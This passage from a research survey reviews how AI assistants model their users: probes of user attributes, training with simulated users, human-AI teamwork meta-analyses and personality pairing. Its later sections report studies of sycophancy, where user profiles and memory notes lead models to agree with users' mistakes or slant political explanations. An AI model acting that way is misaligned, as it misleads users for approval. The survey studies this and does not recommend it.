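The third column comes from *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), which repeated the reading test without a language model, using a classifier based only on the frequencies of words and short strings of letters. The classifier did about as well as the probes. The role-played users' wording revealed their attributes, so a probe could have succeeded by picking up traces of the words. The published accuracies therefore neither establish nor rule out that the network has a user model. A fair test would need conversations in which the wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

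The steering results are better evidence, because they show that these patterns affect what the chatbot writes. In one case, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but said there were no direct flights after the researchers set the user's status to low. Still, a large change to the activations could make answers sound written for a poorer person even if the network doesn't normally estimate the user's status.

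A later paper, *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), trained similar probes on other models and added race to the attributes. It also asked the models directly about their users. When a model named no demographic group, it usually replied that it had no access to personal data unless the user shared it. Asking an assistant what it assumes about a user therefore cannot replace examining its internal representations.

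*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced which individual neurons contribute to a model's guess about its user, showing how the guess is computed, which a probe does not. In one example, a user mentions lifting heavy weights and asks for the summary box of an imaginary Wikipedia article about themselves, and the model fills in "male". But the box has a field for gender, which prompts a guess that the model might not make if the same user asked for a training plan.

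### A dashboard for users

Chen and colleagues built their probes into TalkTuner, a chat window with a panel beside it. The panel shows the current estimate of each attribute, which starts as "unknown", and the confidence level of that estimate. A user who disagrees can fix an attribute at 100% or 0%, and the chatbot then rewrites its answer.

Nineteen people tried the panel and liked seeing the estimates, which helped them notice biased answers. They also felt more in control. Sixteen of them were students or researchers and all had used chatbots before, so the general public might react differently. A probe might also be picking up the user's wording while the chatbot doesn't use the same estimate. The panel would then show users an estimate that had no influence on the answer. The controls would still work, since they act on the activations directly.

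### Rewarding a reply for what it leads to

Estimating who a user is doesn't tell an assistant how to help them. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (Petridis, Liu et al., 2026) asked 16 professionals to write instructions for a long project twice, once for a colleague and once for an AI system. Participants gave the colleague a goal and room to explore, but they gave the AI rigid, exhaustive instructions because they doubted that it could work out what they meant. Yet they wanted an AI that would question an unclear request before starting work.

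Common training methods discourage such questions. They reward each reply separately, and a full draft usually looks more helpful than a question. CollabLLM, a training method from Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead rewards a reply for how the whole conversation turns out:

$$\text{MR}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}\left[R^*(h_j, m_j, f_j \mid g)\right]$$

The reply is $m_j$, the conversation up to that point is $h_j$, and $f_j$ is a possible continuation. The user's goal, $g$, is hidden from the assistant, as in an assistance game. $R^*$ scores the complete conversation on whether it achieved the goal and how engaging it was, with a penalty for the amount of text the user had to read and write.

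The method estimates this average by having a language model play the user and continue the conversation for a few turns after a candidate reply. It does this several times, scores the results, and trains the assistant to prefer replies with higher averages. Suppose a user asks for an article without naming the audience, and two audiences are equally likely. An article for the right audience scores 0.8 and one for the wrong audience scores 0.4, so writing immediately scores 0.6 on average. Asking about the audience first scores 0.8, minus perhaps 0.05 for the extra reading and writing. A reward based only on the first reply would favour the article, because a question completes none of the task.

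Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in this way and tested it with simulated users on documents, code and mathematics. On the mathematics problems, accuracy was 11.0% for the original model, 12.5% when it was prompted to ask questions, and 16.5% after the best version of the training. The prompted model sometimes asked unnecessary questions. In the document task, looking further ahead in the simulated conversations generally improved results.

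### Predicting the reply before sending the draft

CollabLLM uses simulated conversations only in training. Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, describe an assistant, CToM, that also predicts the user's response while it works. In each turn it chooses to ask a question, write a draft, or submit the draft it last showed. If it writes a draft, it goes through a hidden loop:

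1. It writes the draft and predicts what the user would reply.
2. A fixed set of rules classifies the predicted reply as satisfied or unsatisfied.
3. If the reply is unsatisfied, the assistant revises the draft and predicts again, up to three times.
4. The user sees only the last draft.

Reinforcement learning rewards conversations that do better than others on the same task. At the same time, the assistant learns to predict the simulated user's replies by giving a high probability to the words the user actually wrote. After the conversation ends, the simulated user also replies to the discarded drafts, so every prediction can be compared with an actual reply.

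| Version | Mathematics | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 48.9 | 17.9 |
| CToM without training in prediction | 77.8 | 47.0 | 18.0 |
| CToM | 79.6 | 51.1 | 19.1 |

The mathematics score is the percentage of problems solved, the coding score is the percentage of tests passed, and the writing score measures overlap with a reference article. In mathematics, CToM scored 5.5 points higher than its baseline, but 3.7 of those points came from the way the assistant planned, drafted and revised, without any training in prediction. In coding, the whole gain came from prediction training. Zeng and colleagues also compared versions trained without a penalty for the user's effort, and prediction training raised the score on all three tasks in that comparison too.

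It also reduced the number of replies the user had to write, by 8% in coding and 17% in writing. These figures compare versions of CToM. The baseline usually stopped after its first article, while CToM averaged almost five turns on an article, so its articles were better but took more work from the user. The reward did little to discourage this, because its maximum penalty for user effort equalled only one point on a 100-point task score.

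After training, CToM asked questions in about a third of its turns on the writing task, where the request left most of the content open, but almost never in mathematics or coding. A mathematics problem already contains what the assistant needs, so asking a question mostly wastes a turn. Adding a bonus that kept questions frequent lowered scores on all three tasks.

The method is closely tailored to its simulated user. The rules for recognising satisfaction come from phrases in tens of thousands of the simulator's replies. The simulator also had reference information about each task. In mathematics, it never revealed the answer, but the conversation ended as soon as the assistant showed the right one. Someone who needs help with a problem usually can't give such reliable feedback.

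### A teacher that can see the user's state

*Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem. A good reply often depends on beliefs and worries that the user hasn't mentioned, so ordinary conversations contain few examples of an assistant that understood them. Designers can write down these beliefs and worries when the user is simulated.

At each turn, a language model updates a record of the user's state, which includes unresolved goals, values, mood and trust in the assistant. A second step then writes the user's message from this state. A teacher model, which can read both the state and the conversation, writes the reply. Finally, the researchers train a student model to reproduce the teacher's replies from the conversation alone, without access to the state in training or in use.

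When several states fit the same conversation, the student can at best learn a mixture of the teacher's replies:

$$\bar{q}(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q(\cdot \mid x)}\left[q(y \mid x, s)\right]$$

where $x$ is the conversation, $s$ the hidden state and $y$ the reply. Suppose a user asks for an explanation of a letter about a rent increase. If 70% of the simulated users who write this are afraid of losing their home, and the others only want to check the sum, an ideally trained student will give the reassuring reply 70% of the time. It has learned how common each worry is among simulated users. If most real tenants only want to check the sum, it will often misjudge them.

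Wang and colleagues trained student models from three families. The share of replies that respected preferences from earlier in the conversation rose by 33.4 percentage points for Qwen, 40.9 for Llama and 26.6 for OLMo. On BigToM, a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs and actions, Qwen and Llama improved, but OLMo lost 8.2 points on beliefs and 7.0 on actions. Training on the teacher's replies produced most of the gain in following preferences. Llama's share rose from 24.5% to 66.0% when it trained on those replies alone, and fell to 22.7% when it trained only on questions and answers about the simulated users.

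The student models were small. After training, Qwen scored 56.8% on following preferences, while GPT-5-mini scored 90.8% without the training. The method helps a weak model, but these results can't show how much it would help a strong one.

### How simulated users differ from people

CollabLLM, CToM, Mind2Dialogue and MultiSessionCollab depend on user simulators. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people. Both groups played airline or shop customers in the same 165 tasks, served by the same AI agent.

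The researchers scored each simulator's likeness to people from 0 to 100, averaging six measures. Four covered behaviour: style, how much information the customer gave at once, how they handled uncertainty, and how they reacted when things went wrong. The other two covered the agent's success rates and the customers' ratings. The best simulator scored 76.0, compared with 92.7 when separate groups of people were scored against each other.

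Simulated customers were easier to serve than real ones. The agent completed up to 77.8% of tasks with simulators, compared with 63.6% with people. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29%. Many simulators also gave all their details in one message and rarely complained.

Simulators were also poor at judging the agent. GPT-5.1 gave it much higher ratings than people did for being human-like, and higher ratings for willingness to use it again. The benchmark's automatic task scoring also often disagreed with people, who considered the task successful in 71% of the conversations it marked as failures. An assistant trained on either signal could learn to satisfy a standard that its users don't share.

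The people in this study were also acting from a script about a booking or an order, so real customers with their own money at stake might differ from the simulators even more.

*SimulatorArena* (2025) reported more encouraging results, using 909 conversations between people and language models about mathematics tutoring and document writing. When simulators had a profile of a user's background and writing style, their ratings of assistants had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with people's ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The two findings are compatible, because a simulator that overstates how well every assistant works can still put most of them in roughly the right order. It may therefore be good enough for choosing between two assistants.

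### Whether a better simulator trains a better assistant

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how these differences affect training. They trained copies of one small assistant, each with a different simulator, and kept everything else the same. One simulator was a language model told to play a user. Another was the same model after further training on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

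Then 283 people wrote blog posts, stories or personal statements with two assistants side by side, choosing the better reply at each turn. When one of the two was the untrained assistant, they preferred the assistant trained with the role-player 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance, and the one trained with the more realistic simulator 58.1% of the time.

The assistant trained with the role-player improved from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when that simulator played the user, but it reached only 72.9 with the realistic simulator. The agents in *Overcooked* that had trained with copies of themselves failed similarly with unfamiliar partners. A larger role-player didn't significantly help, but a larger simulator trained on real messages produced a better assistant. On a separate set of real requests, training with the realistic simulator helped most in creative writing and didn't help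 in mathematics or coding, where success depends mainly on solving the problem.

A simulator trained on real messages can still be unrealistic for some purposes. In a study by Zhou and colleagues, one such simulator, UserLM-8B, scored only 62.0 for likeness and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues attribute the poor results of specialised simulators to trouble following complex instructions. A simulator can be good at open conversation but unable to play a customer who wants to change a particular booking.

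### What happened with real users

Wu and colleagues tested CollabLLM with 201 online workers, who wrote documents with either it or an assistant that lacked the special training. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM, and people spent 10.4% less time. This is the best evidence that any of the four methods helps people, but it seems at odds with the finding by Suh and colleagues, because CollabLLM also used a role-playing simulator. Wu and colleagues told their simulator to copy the style of the user's earlier messages and behave in typical human ways, which may have made it more useful. The two studies also used different assistants and rewards, so it is unclear why their results differ.

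Mehri and colleagues tested their assistant's memory with 19 people, each of whom completed three sessions with it and three without. The median coding conversation took 8 turns in the first session under both conditions, but by the third it took 6 with memory and 10 without. The participants had adopted preferences from a list and made sure that the assistant followed them, so the study shows that the assistant can remember what real people tell it, but gives little evidence of how much people would care whether it did. Participants also found that a remembered preference worked less well than one they had just repeated, and that memory helped less when the sessions involved different kinds of work.

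Zeng and colleagues call a trial of CToM with people the most important next step, but nobody has reported one. Human annotators approved 98% of a sample of 1,240 Mind2Dialogue training conversations, but they didn't use the resulting assistant.

### Whether theory-of-mind skill carries over to help

If a general skill at theory of mind made an assistant more helpful, developers could avoid some of these difficulties by training and testing that skill with stories like the one about Sally and her marble. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does, using four methods that raise scores on such tests. Two used prompts, such as telling the model to take the other person's perspective, and two used further training. They applied the methods to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, except for one training method that they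 could use only on Llama.

None of the methods significantly improved results in simulated conversations about mathematics, physics, moral questions, coding or editing. On the question-answering tasks, GPT-4o's overall score changed by −0.6 to +0.3 points, and Llama's fell by 0.4 to 1.8. Results were better for emotional support, where GPT-4o's average rating for counselling conversations rose from 7.37 to 7.58 with either prompting method. But both training methods significantly lowered Llama's ratings for ethical conduct.

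A hundred people then discussed a personal problem, such as a crisis at work, and ranked the replies from the different versions. They showed no significant preference. For GPT-4o, the most popular version came first 29% of the time and the original 22%, but participants agreed so little with each other that the difference could easily be due to chance.

Gong and colleagues used people only for the emotional conversations, reasoning that simulations can already assess practical tasks reliably. The comparison by Zhou and colleagues makes that doubtful. An assistant that is good at noticing confusion or annoyance has little chance to show it when the simulated user is patient and explains everything. Many of the practical tasks were also fully stated questions, so understanding the user could add little.

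The OLMo model in Mind2Dialogue shows the opposite pattern, becoming better at following users' preferences and worse at reasoning about beliefs in stories. With a story, a model has all the facts and must draw one conclusion, whereas an assistant helping someone has to find out the relevant facts and then know what to do about them. Wang and colleagues cite SimpleToM, an earlier work in which models correctly identified what a character knew but mispredicted what the character would do.

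CToM trains a narrower skill, predicting what a particular user will say about a particular draft, and uses those predictions directly to improve the draft. More accurate predictions were associated with larger improvements from revision. This is a more promising link between modelling people and helping them than scores on story tests, but so far all the users have been simulated.

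## What experiments show about people and AI working together

Researchers have run hundreds of experiments in which real people do a task with AI. The tasks range from spotting fake hotel reviews to translating computer code, and each experiment scores performance differently. A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, therefore needs a common unit, usually Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

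### Augmentation without synergy

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, the AI alone, and the two together performed. Many had several conditions, so there were 370 effect sizes in all.

People working with AI did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), which is called augmentation. But they did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07), so on average there was no synergy.

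People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Even so, people gained most over working alone when the AI was better. Campagner and colleagues found a similar split in their clinical datasets.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface and the same AI accuracy for different tasks:

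| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. On both tasks, people and the AI together could have done better than either alone. If they made their errors independently, at least one of them would have been right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. The participants came close to that limit with the birds but fell far below it with the reviews.

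The results also depended on the kind of task. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) gives detecting deepfakes and diagnosing patients as examples of decision tasks, and summarising social media posts and generating images as examples of creation tasks. People and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone on decision tasks (*g* = −0.27), but better on creation tasks (*g* = 0.19). The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks could be due to chance because it was based on only 34 effect sizes.

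In more than 95% of the systems these experiments tested, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, and their average result (*g* = 0.22) was too uncertain to show whether this helps. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence about AI advice but weak evidence about other arrangements, such as deferral.

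### The same pattern with generative AI

Most of those experiments used older AI that classifies or predicts. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. AI agents search for papers, extract the numbers from them and add new studies on a schedule. By 26 October 2026, they had screened 15,495 records and included 420 papers.

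| | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Effect sizes for augmentation | 370 | 1,955 |
| Augmentation (95% interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Effect sizes for synergy | 370 | 171 |
| Synergy (95% interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The two analyses agree even though they share almost no studies. The small differences between them don't show a trend, because the intervals overlap and the update also included experiments that never tested the AI alone. Those experiments supplied more than 90% of its effect sizes. The synergy result comes from only 54 experiments, and when Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight with unusual results, the loss shrank to −0.20 but remained significant.

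Augmentation and synergy were both higher when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different sub-tasks (p = 0.005 and p = 0.031). This fits the case for dividing work by complementary strengths, but the evidence is tentative. The researchers tested many features of the experiments one at a time and didn't correct for the number of tests. If 20 features made no difference, we would still expect one to reach p = 0.05 by chance. Experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways, such as using easier tasks.

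The averages are a poor guide to any particular system, because in both analyses more than 90% of the variation between results reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. The update's figure for augmentation may also be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger effects. This can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, though a second check found no sign of missing studies.

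Using AI agents to do the analysis can introduce errors. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. An auditing agent built on another company's model did the same, and agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions made after reading the full text. It found no wrong numbers in the 30 papers whose data it checked, but a sample that small can't rule out errors in up to one paper in ten.

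The update includes only peer-reviewed papers, so its experiments tested older models than the ones people use now. If the 2024 split still holds, stronger models will help people more but make synergy harder to achieve.

### Whether people had a chance to learn

To use an AI's advice well, people have to learn when it tends to be right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that few gave participants a chance to do this. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 tasks, with no practice beforehand. Only ten papers included conditions in which participants found out whether their answers had been right.

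Berger and colleagues then compared synergy with and without this feedback:

| Effect sizes | With feedback | Without feedback | Difference (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.12 | −0.17 | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
| Where the AI explained its answers | 0.30 | −0.31 | 0.60 (0 to 0.94) |

(The model estimates each difference separately, so the differences don't exactly match the other two columns.) When the AI gave no explanations, feedback had no clear effect. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations improve synergy mainly when people can check them against the results. Someone who sees that the AI is usually wrong when its explanations mention a certain detail can learn to distrust those explanations.

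The idea is plausible and fits the experiment by Li and Steyvers, in which people with immediate feedback used the AI's confidence well. Berger and colleagues also looked at three studies with data on each round, and found that participants moved towards the better-performing AI over time if they had useful information to learn from. Most studies report only an average over all rounds, which would understate how well people do after practice.

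But the comparison doesn't prove that feedback causes synergy, since none of the 74 papers varied feedback while keeping everything else the same. Researchers who gave feedback may also have chosen different tasks or a different kind of AI. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis, adding each of the other known features in turn, and the effects kept the same direction in all 12 versions. That makes some alternative explanations less likely, but it can't rule out effects of features that nobody recorded.

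The evidence for combining feedback with explanations is also limited. The interval extends down to zero, and only 24 effect sizes involved both. According to the supplement by Berger and colleagues, four papers tested explanations together with feedback. One was the 2021 study by Bansal, Wu and colleagues described earlier. Its AI was about as accurate as its participants, which probably made synergy easier to achieve with or without feedback. Participants got feedback whether or not they saw explanations, so the study is one of the few direct tests of adding explanations to feedback. It found no benefit from adding them.

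### Researchers checking published research

Most of these experiments used short tasks, often with online workers. A trial that gave experts a longer and more realistic job found no augmentation. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (June 2026), Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team tried to reproduce the results of published social science papers using the papers' data and code, looked for coding errors, and proposed further checks. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some let ChatGPT lead with as little human guidance as possible.

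| Team | Results reproduced | Major errors found per team, compared with people only |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 94% | – |
| AI-assisted | 91% | 0.7 fewer |
| AI-led | 37% | 1.1 fewer |

The last column comes from an earlier version of the study, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*. The assisted teams had little room to improve at reproducing results, because people succeeded 94% of the time without help. More worryingly, the assisted teams found fewer major errors. AI assistance is the likely reason, because the teams were assigned at random. Teams may have trusted ChatGPT when it found nothing wrong, or spent time writing prompts instead of reading the code.

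The 37% is a poor guide to what AI can do now. Brodeur circulated a working paper on the study in January 2025, so the teams used a version of ChatGPT that is now about two years old or more, and the published paper calls the figure a lower bound. Another paper from June 2026 is titled *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce published results, as saturated, meaning the best agents score too high for the test to separate them. A new trial with these agents might well reverse the ranking of the three kinds of team. It would still need to count the errors each team missed, because a team can reproduce a paper's numbers without noticing errors in the code behind them.

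### What these comparisons leave out

Most of this evidence compares people who have AI with people who don't. To show that user models help, an experiment has to compare two groups who use the same AI, with a user model in only one of them. The trials of AI tutors lacked this comparison. Suppose people score 60 alone, 70 with an ordinary assistant and 72 with an assistant that models them. An experiment that compared only people working alone with people using the second assistant would find a gain of 12 points, but only 2 of those points would come from the user model.

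Researchers seldom make this comparison, partly because large experiments are expensive. An experiment needs about 63 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.5 standard deviations, which is roughly the average for augmentation. It needs about 1,570 in each group to detect an effect of 0.1, which might be realistic for adding a user model to an assistant that is already good.

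Some studies described earlier come close, but they used games or short decision tasks. The *Overcooked* experiments compared AI partners trained with and without a model of people, and the adaptive-advice experiments compared tailored advice with constant advice.

Profiles of users can predict how people respond to AI, but that doesn't show that a system should use them. *Individual and team profiling to support theory of mind* sorted players on a series of missions by profile, as a step towards AI advisers that understand their teams. Teams had a human adviser, an AI adviser or none, and their performance depended on the combination of profile and adviser. This suggests that teams differ in ways an adviser could adapt to. The study didn't test whether adapting helps, which would have required comparing an AI adviser that used the profiles with one that didn't.

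"Synergy" can mean different things. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that the usual comparisons can't show whether a person and an AI add their separate contributions, replace each other's work, or produce something that depends on both. It proposes using the word only for the last case. A team could outperform both its members simply because the person handles the east wing of a building and the robot handles the west wing. The meta-analyses count that as synergy, even though neither needs to understand the other.

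### Matching the AI's personality to the person

In *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, Ju and Aral (2025) point out that earlier experiments generally gave all participants identical AI tools. Their own experiment varied the AI. In October 2024, 1,258 people recruited online each spent 40 minutes making advertisements for a think tank's annual report with an assistant based on GPT-4o. The assistant could chat, edit the text and choose or generate pictures.

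Participants first answered ten questions that measured the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The researchers randomly set each of these traits to high or low in the AI's prompt. The pairs made 7,266 advertisements, and another 1,168 people rated the text, the picture and how likely they were to click.

Out of 25 possible pairings of a human trait with an AI trait, these had the largest effects on overall quality:

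| Person | AI | Effect on quality, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Extraverted | Conscientious | −0.39 |
| Conscientious | Agreeable | −0.29 |
| Neurotic | Conscientious | −0.26 |

All three remained significant after correction for the number of pairings tested. But each estimate is the change in the effect of the AI's trait between the lowest and highest possible scores on the person's trait, and most people differ by much less than that. For two people a quarter of the scale apart in extraversion, the first effect would be only about 0.1.

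Neither similarity nor contrast in personality reliably predicted which pairings of person and AI would write better text. Extraverted people wrote better text with an extraverted AI, and conscientious people with a conscientious one, but people high in openness also did better with a conscientious AI. The researchers used a language model to label the chat logs. According to its labels, the AI pushed back slightly less and took direction slightly more in the three worst pairings, which may partly explain the lower quality of their text.

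The effect on sales is less certain. Ju and Aral ran 1,152 of the advertisements on the social network X, where those with text quality one standard deviation higher had a 7.0% higher click rate. They multiply this by 0.39 to estimate that the worst pairing loses about 2.7% of clicks. In doing so, they apply a figure for text quality to a change in overall quality and assume that better ratings cause the extra clicks.

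After the correction, none of the pairings had a significant effect on how participants rated the teamwork. How good the work is may therefore be separate from how much people enjoy the collaboration. In another experiment, reported in *Human–AI collaboration*, people preferred AI partners that considered their intentions and let them contribute meaningfully, while a partner's objective performance did not strongly predict whether they liked it. An assistant that learned which personality its user preferred might not choose the one that led to the best advertisements.

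Ju and Aral assigned the AI's personality at random rather than adapting it to the user, and they acknowledge that they couldn't have fully predicted which pairings would work. Their results suggest that information about the user could be valuable, but a system would have to use it to choose a personality for new people and then do better than the best single personality for everyone. That could be hard, because across all participants an extraverted AI led to better text and a conscientious one to worse text. A designer could therefore gain something by giving everybody an extraverted, less conscientious AI, without any user model.

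### People who understand the AI better

The person's model of the machine may matter as well. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, studied 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without AI. Their performance was 29 percentage points higher with GPT-4o and 23 points higher with Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. Riedl and Weidmann call this gain synergy, but this report calls it augmentation because the comparison is with people working alone.

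They wanted to separate skill at solving problems from skill at working with AI. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of questions together. In its simplest form, the probability that someone with ability $a$ correctly answers a question of difficulty $d$ is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-d)}}$$

Riedl and Weidmann estimated each person's ability to answer questions alone and, separately, with AI. On a question with a difficulty of 1, someone with a solo ability of 0 has a 27% chance of answering correctly alone, and a 62% chance with AI if their ability with AI is 1.5. Someone else with the same solo ability could gain much less. Accounting for difficulty matters because AI helped most on hard questions. Otherwise, people who happened to get more hard questions would seem better at using AI.

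Working well alone and working well with AI proved to be distinct abilities. People with high solo ability still did best overall, but those with low solo ability gained the most from AI. People who were better at theory of mind did better with AI but no better alone. Theory of mind was therefore probably not just a sign of general intelligence, which should have helped in both cases.

The link could still have other causes, because nobody can randomly assign people a level of theory of mind. People who are good at it may also write more clearly or have more patience with a chatbot. Riedl and Weidmann also found that the quality of the AI's replies to the same person varied with how much perspective-taking that person showed at the time. Differences between people can't explain that result, but the difficulty of the question might, because an easier question may be both easier to explain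 to the AI and easier for the AI to answer well.

A model's own accuracy is a weak predictor of who will benefit from it. *ChatBench* turned 396 exam questions into conversations between users and two language models, and found that a model's accuracy when it answered alone did not predict its accuracy with a user. In a conversation, the person decides what to tell the model and whether to believe its answer.

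These findings concern people's theory of mind, whereas most user modelling concerns the machine's understanding of people. Gong and colleagues tried to improve the machine's theory of mind and found little benefit to users. Designers can't easily improve their users' theory of mind, but they can make an AI easier to understand, for example by having it state what it has assumed about a question and what information it lacks. If theory of mind helps because it lets people guess such things, these statements should most help the people who are worst at guessing.

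## How a model of the user can mislead the user

An assistant that models its user can do harm in two ways. Its model of the user may be wrong, as when a tutor mistakes a student who is rushing for one who doesn't understand. Or the model may be right while the assistant's training rewards the wrong thing, such as the user's approval. Better information about the user reduces the first harm but can make the second worse, because the assistant can better predict what the user would like to hear.

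### Knowing what the user would like to hear

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Suppose a user asks whether a herbal supplement prevents colds, and the evidence gives an 80% chance that it doesn't. Training has rewarded the assistant for the probability that its answer is right, plus 0.7 times the probability that the user already agrees with it. If half of all users believe in the supplement and the assistant knows nothing about this one, "it doesn't work" scores 0.8 + 0.35, or 1.15, and "it works" scores 0.55. If a note from an earlier conversation makes it 95% likely that this user believes in the supplement, the scores become 0.835 and 0.865. The assistant then switches to the answer that is probably wrong, even though its evidence about the supplement hasn't changed.

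Agreement is no fault when the user is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore counted only replies that should have challenged the user and didn't. They generated 3,298 messages, each designed to draw agreement from an assistant talking to one particular artificial user, and gave them to 14 models with different information placed in front:

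| Information before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the right user | +6.97 |
| The same profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.53 |
| The same profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Conversation with a user, but no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Profile of a different user | Little change |
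| Long technical conversation only | −1.45 |

The right profile raised the rate for every model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose leaving profiles out, or summarising them differently, when a task calls for correcting the user.

The effect may be less specific to the user than the fifth row suggests. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), most sycophantic replies came on questions where most of the profiles led to one, and only 5.5% came on questions where a quarter of the profiles or fewer did. The difference may come from the questions, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote each message for a particular user.

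*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used the conversations of 38 American students who took their everyday questions to a chatbot for two weeks, sending 90 each on average. The researchers condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person asking had done anything wrong.

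With the memory profiles, the rate rose by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. It did not change significantly for GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. The full conversations raised the rate by only 2 to 12 points for the first three models, even though they contained everything the profiles were based on. The profiles may have had a larger effect partly because they came with an instruction to personalise the reply.

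The students also rated explanations of political topics. These moved about 0.25 to 0.5 points closer to a student's own views on a four-point scale, but only when the model could infer those views correctly. Here a more accurate user model produced more slanted explanations, and a student who wanted a neutral one would have been unlikely to notice the slant.

Results on factual questions are mixed. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that personal information made models more emotionally validating, but that eight of nine models were no more likely to agree with a user's mistake about philosophy, and seven of nine with a mistake about law. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a stored memory that pointed to a wrong answer made all three models tested less accurate. These findings are compatible because the user in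 the first experiment stated the mistake whether or not the model had a profile, so the profile added little, while in the second the memory was the only sign of what the user believed.

### Memories that leave out the correction

Some of this harm comes from how memory systems take notes. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a simulated user states a misconception about science or medicine, or a rule that would excuse bad behaviour. They later had a model answer a question on the same subject, and measured how often it gave the answer the user's belief favoured when it would otherwise have answered correctly.

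On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did this 5.7% of the time when it could read the whole earlier conversation, and 41.2% of the time when it had notes from the memory system Mem0. On science and medicine, the figures were 1.1% and 3.5%.

Mem0 mostly keeps short statements drawn from what the user said, so its notes usually recorded the user's belief correctly but left out the assistant's objections to it. The rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's moral rule (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% if the user took the rule back.

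Bensal and colleagues tried three remedies, and used a separate test to check that the system could still recall facts from long conversations:

| Memory | Switched to the user's answer on moral questions | Correct on the recall test |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Mem0, with a warning that memories may be mistaken | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Mem0, with the assistant's replies included | 20.3% | 75.2% |
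| A prose summary of the conversation | 12.8% | 75.7% |

The summary did best, though its rate was still about twice that of the full conversation. It also could not reconcile new information with old, which would matter more as conversations accumulated. When the assistant's replies were included, Mem0 often recorded the belief and its correction as a single contradictory opinion held by the user. Switching memory off would also lose some correct answers, because stored memories corrected up to 87% of the model's wrong moral answers when the user had been right.

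### Where the reward for agreement comes from

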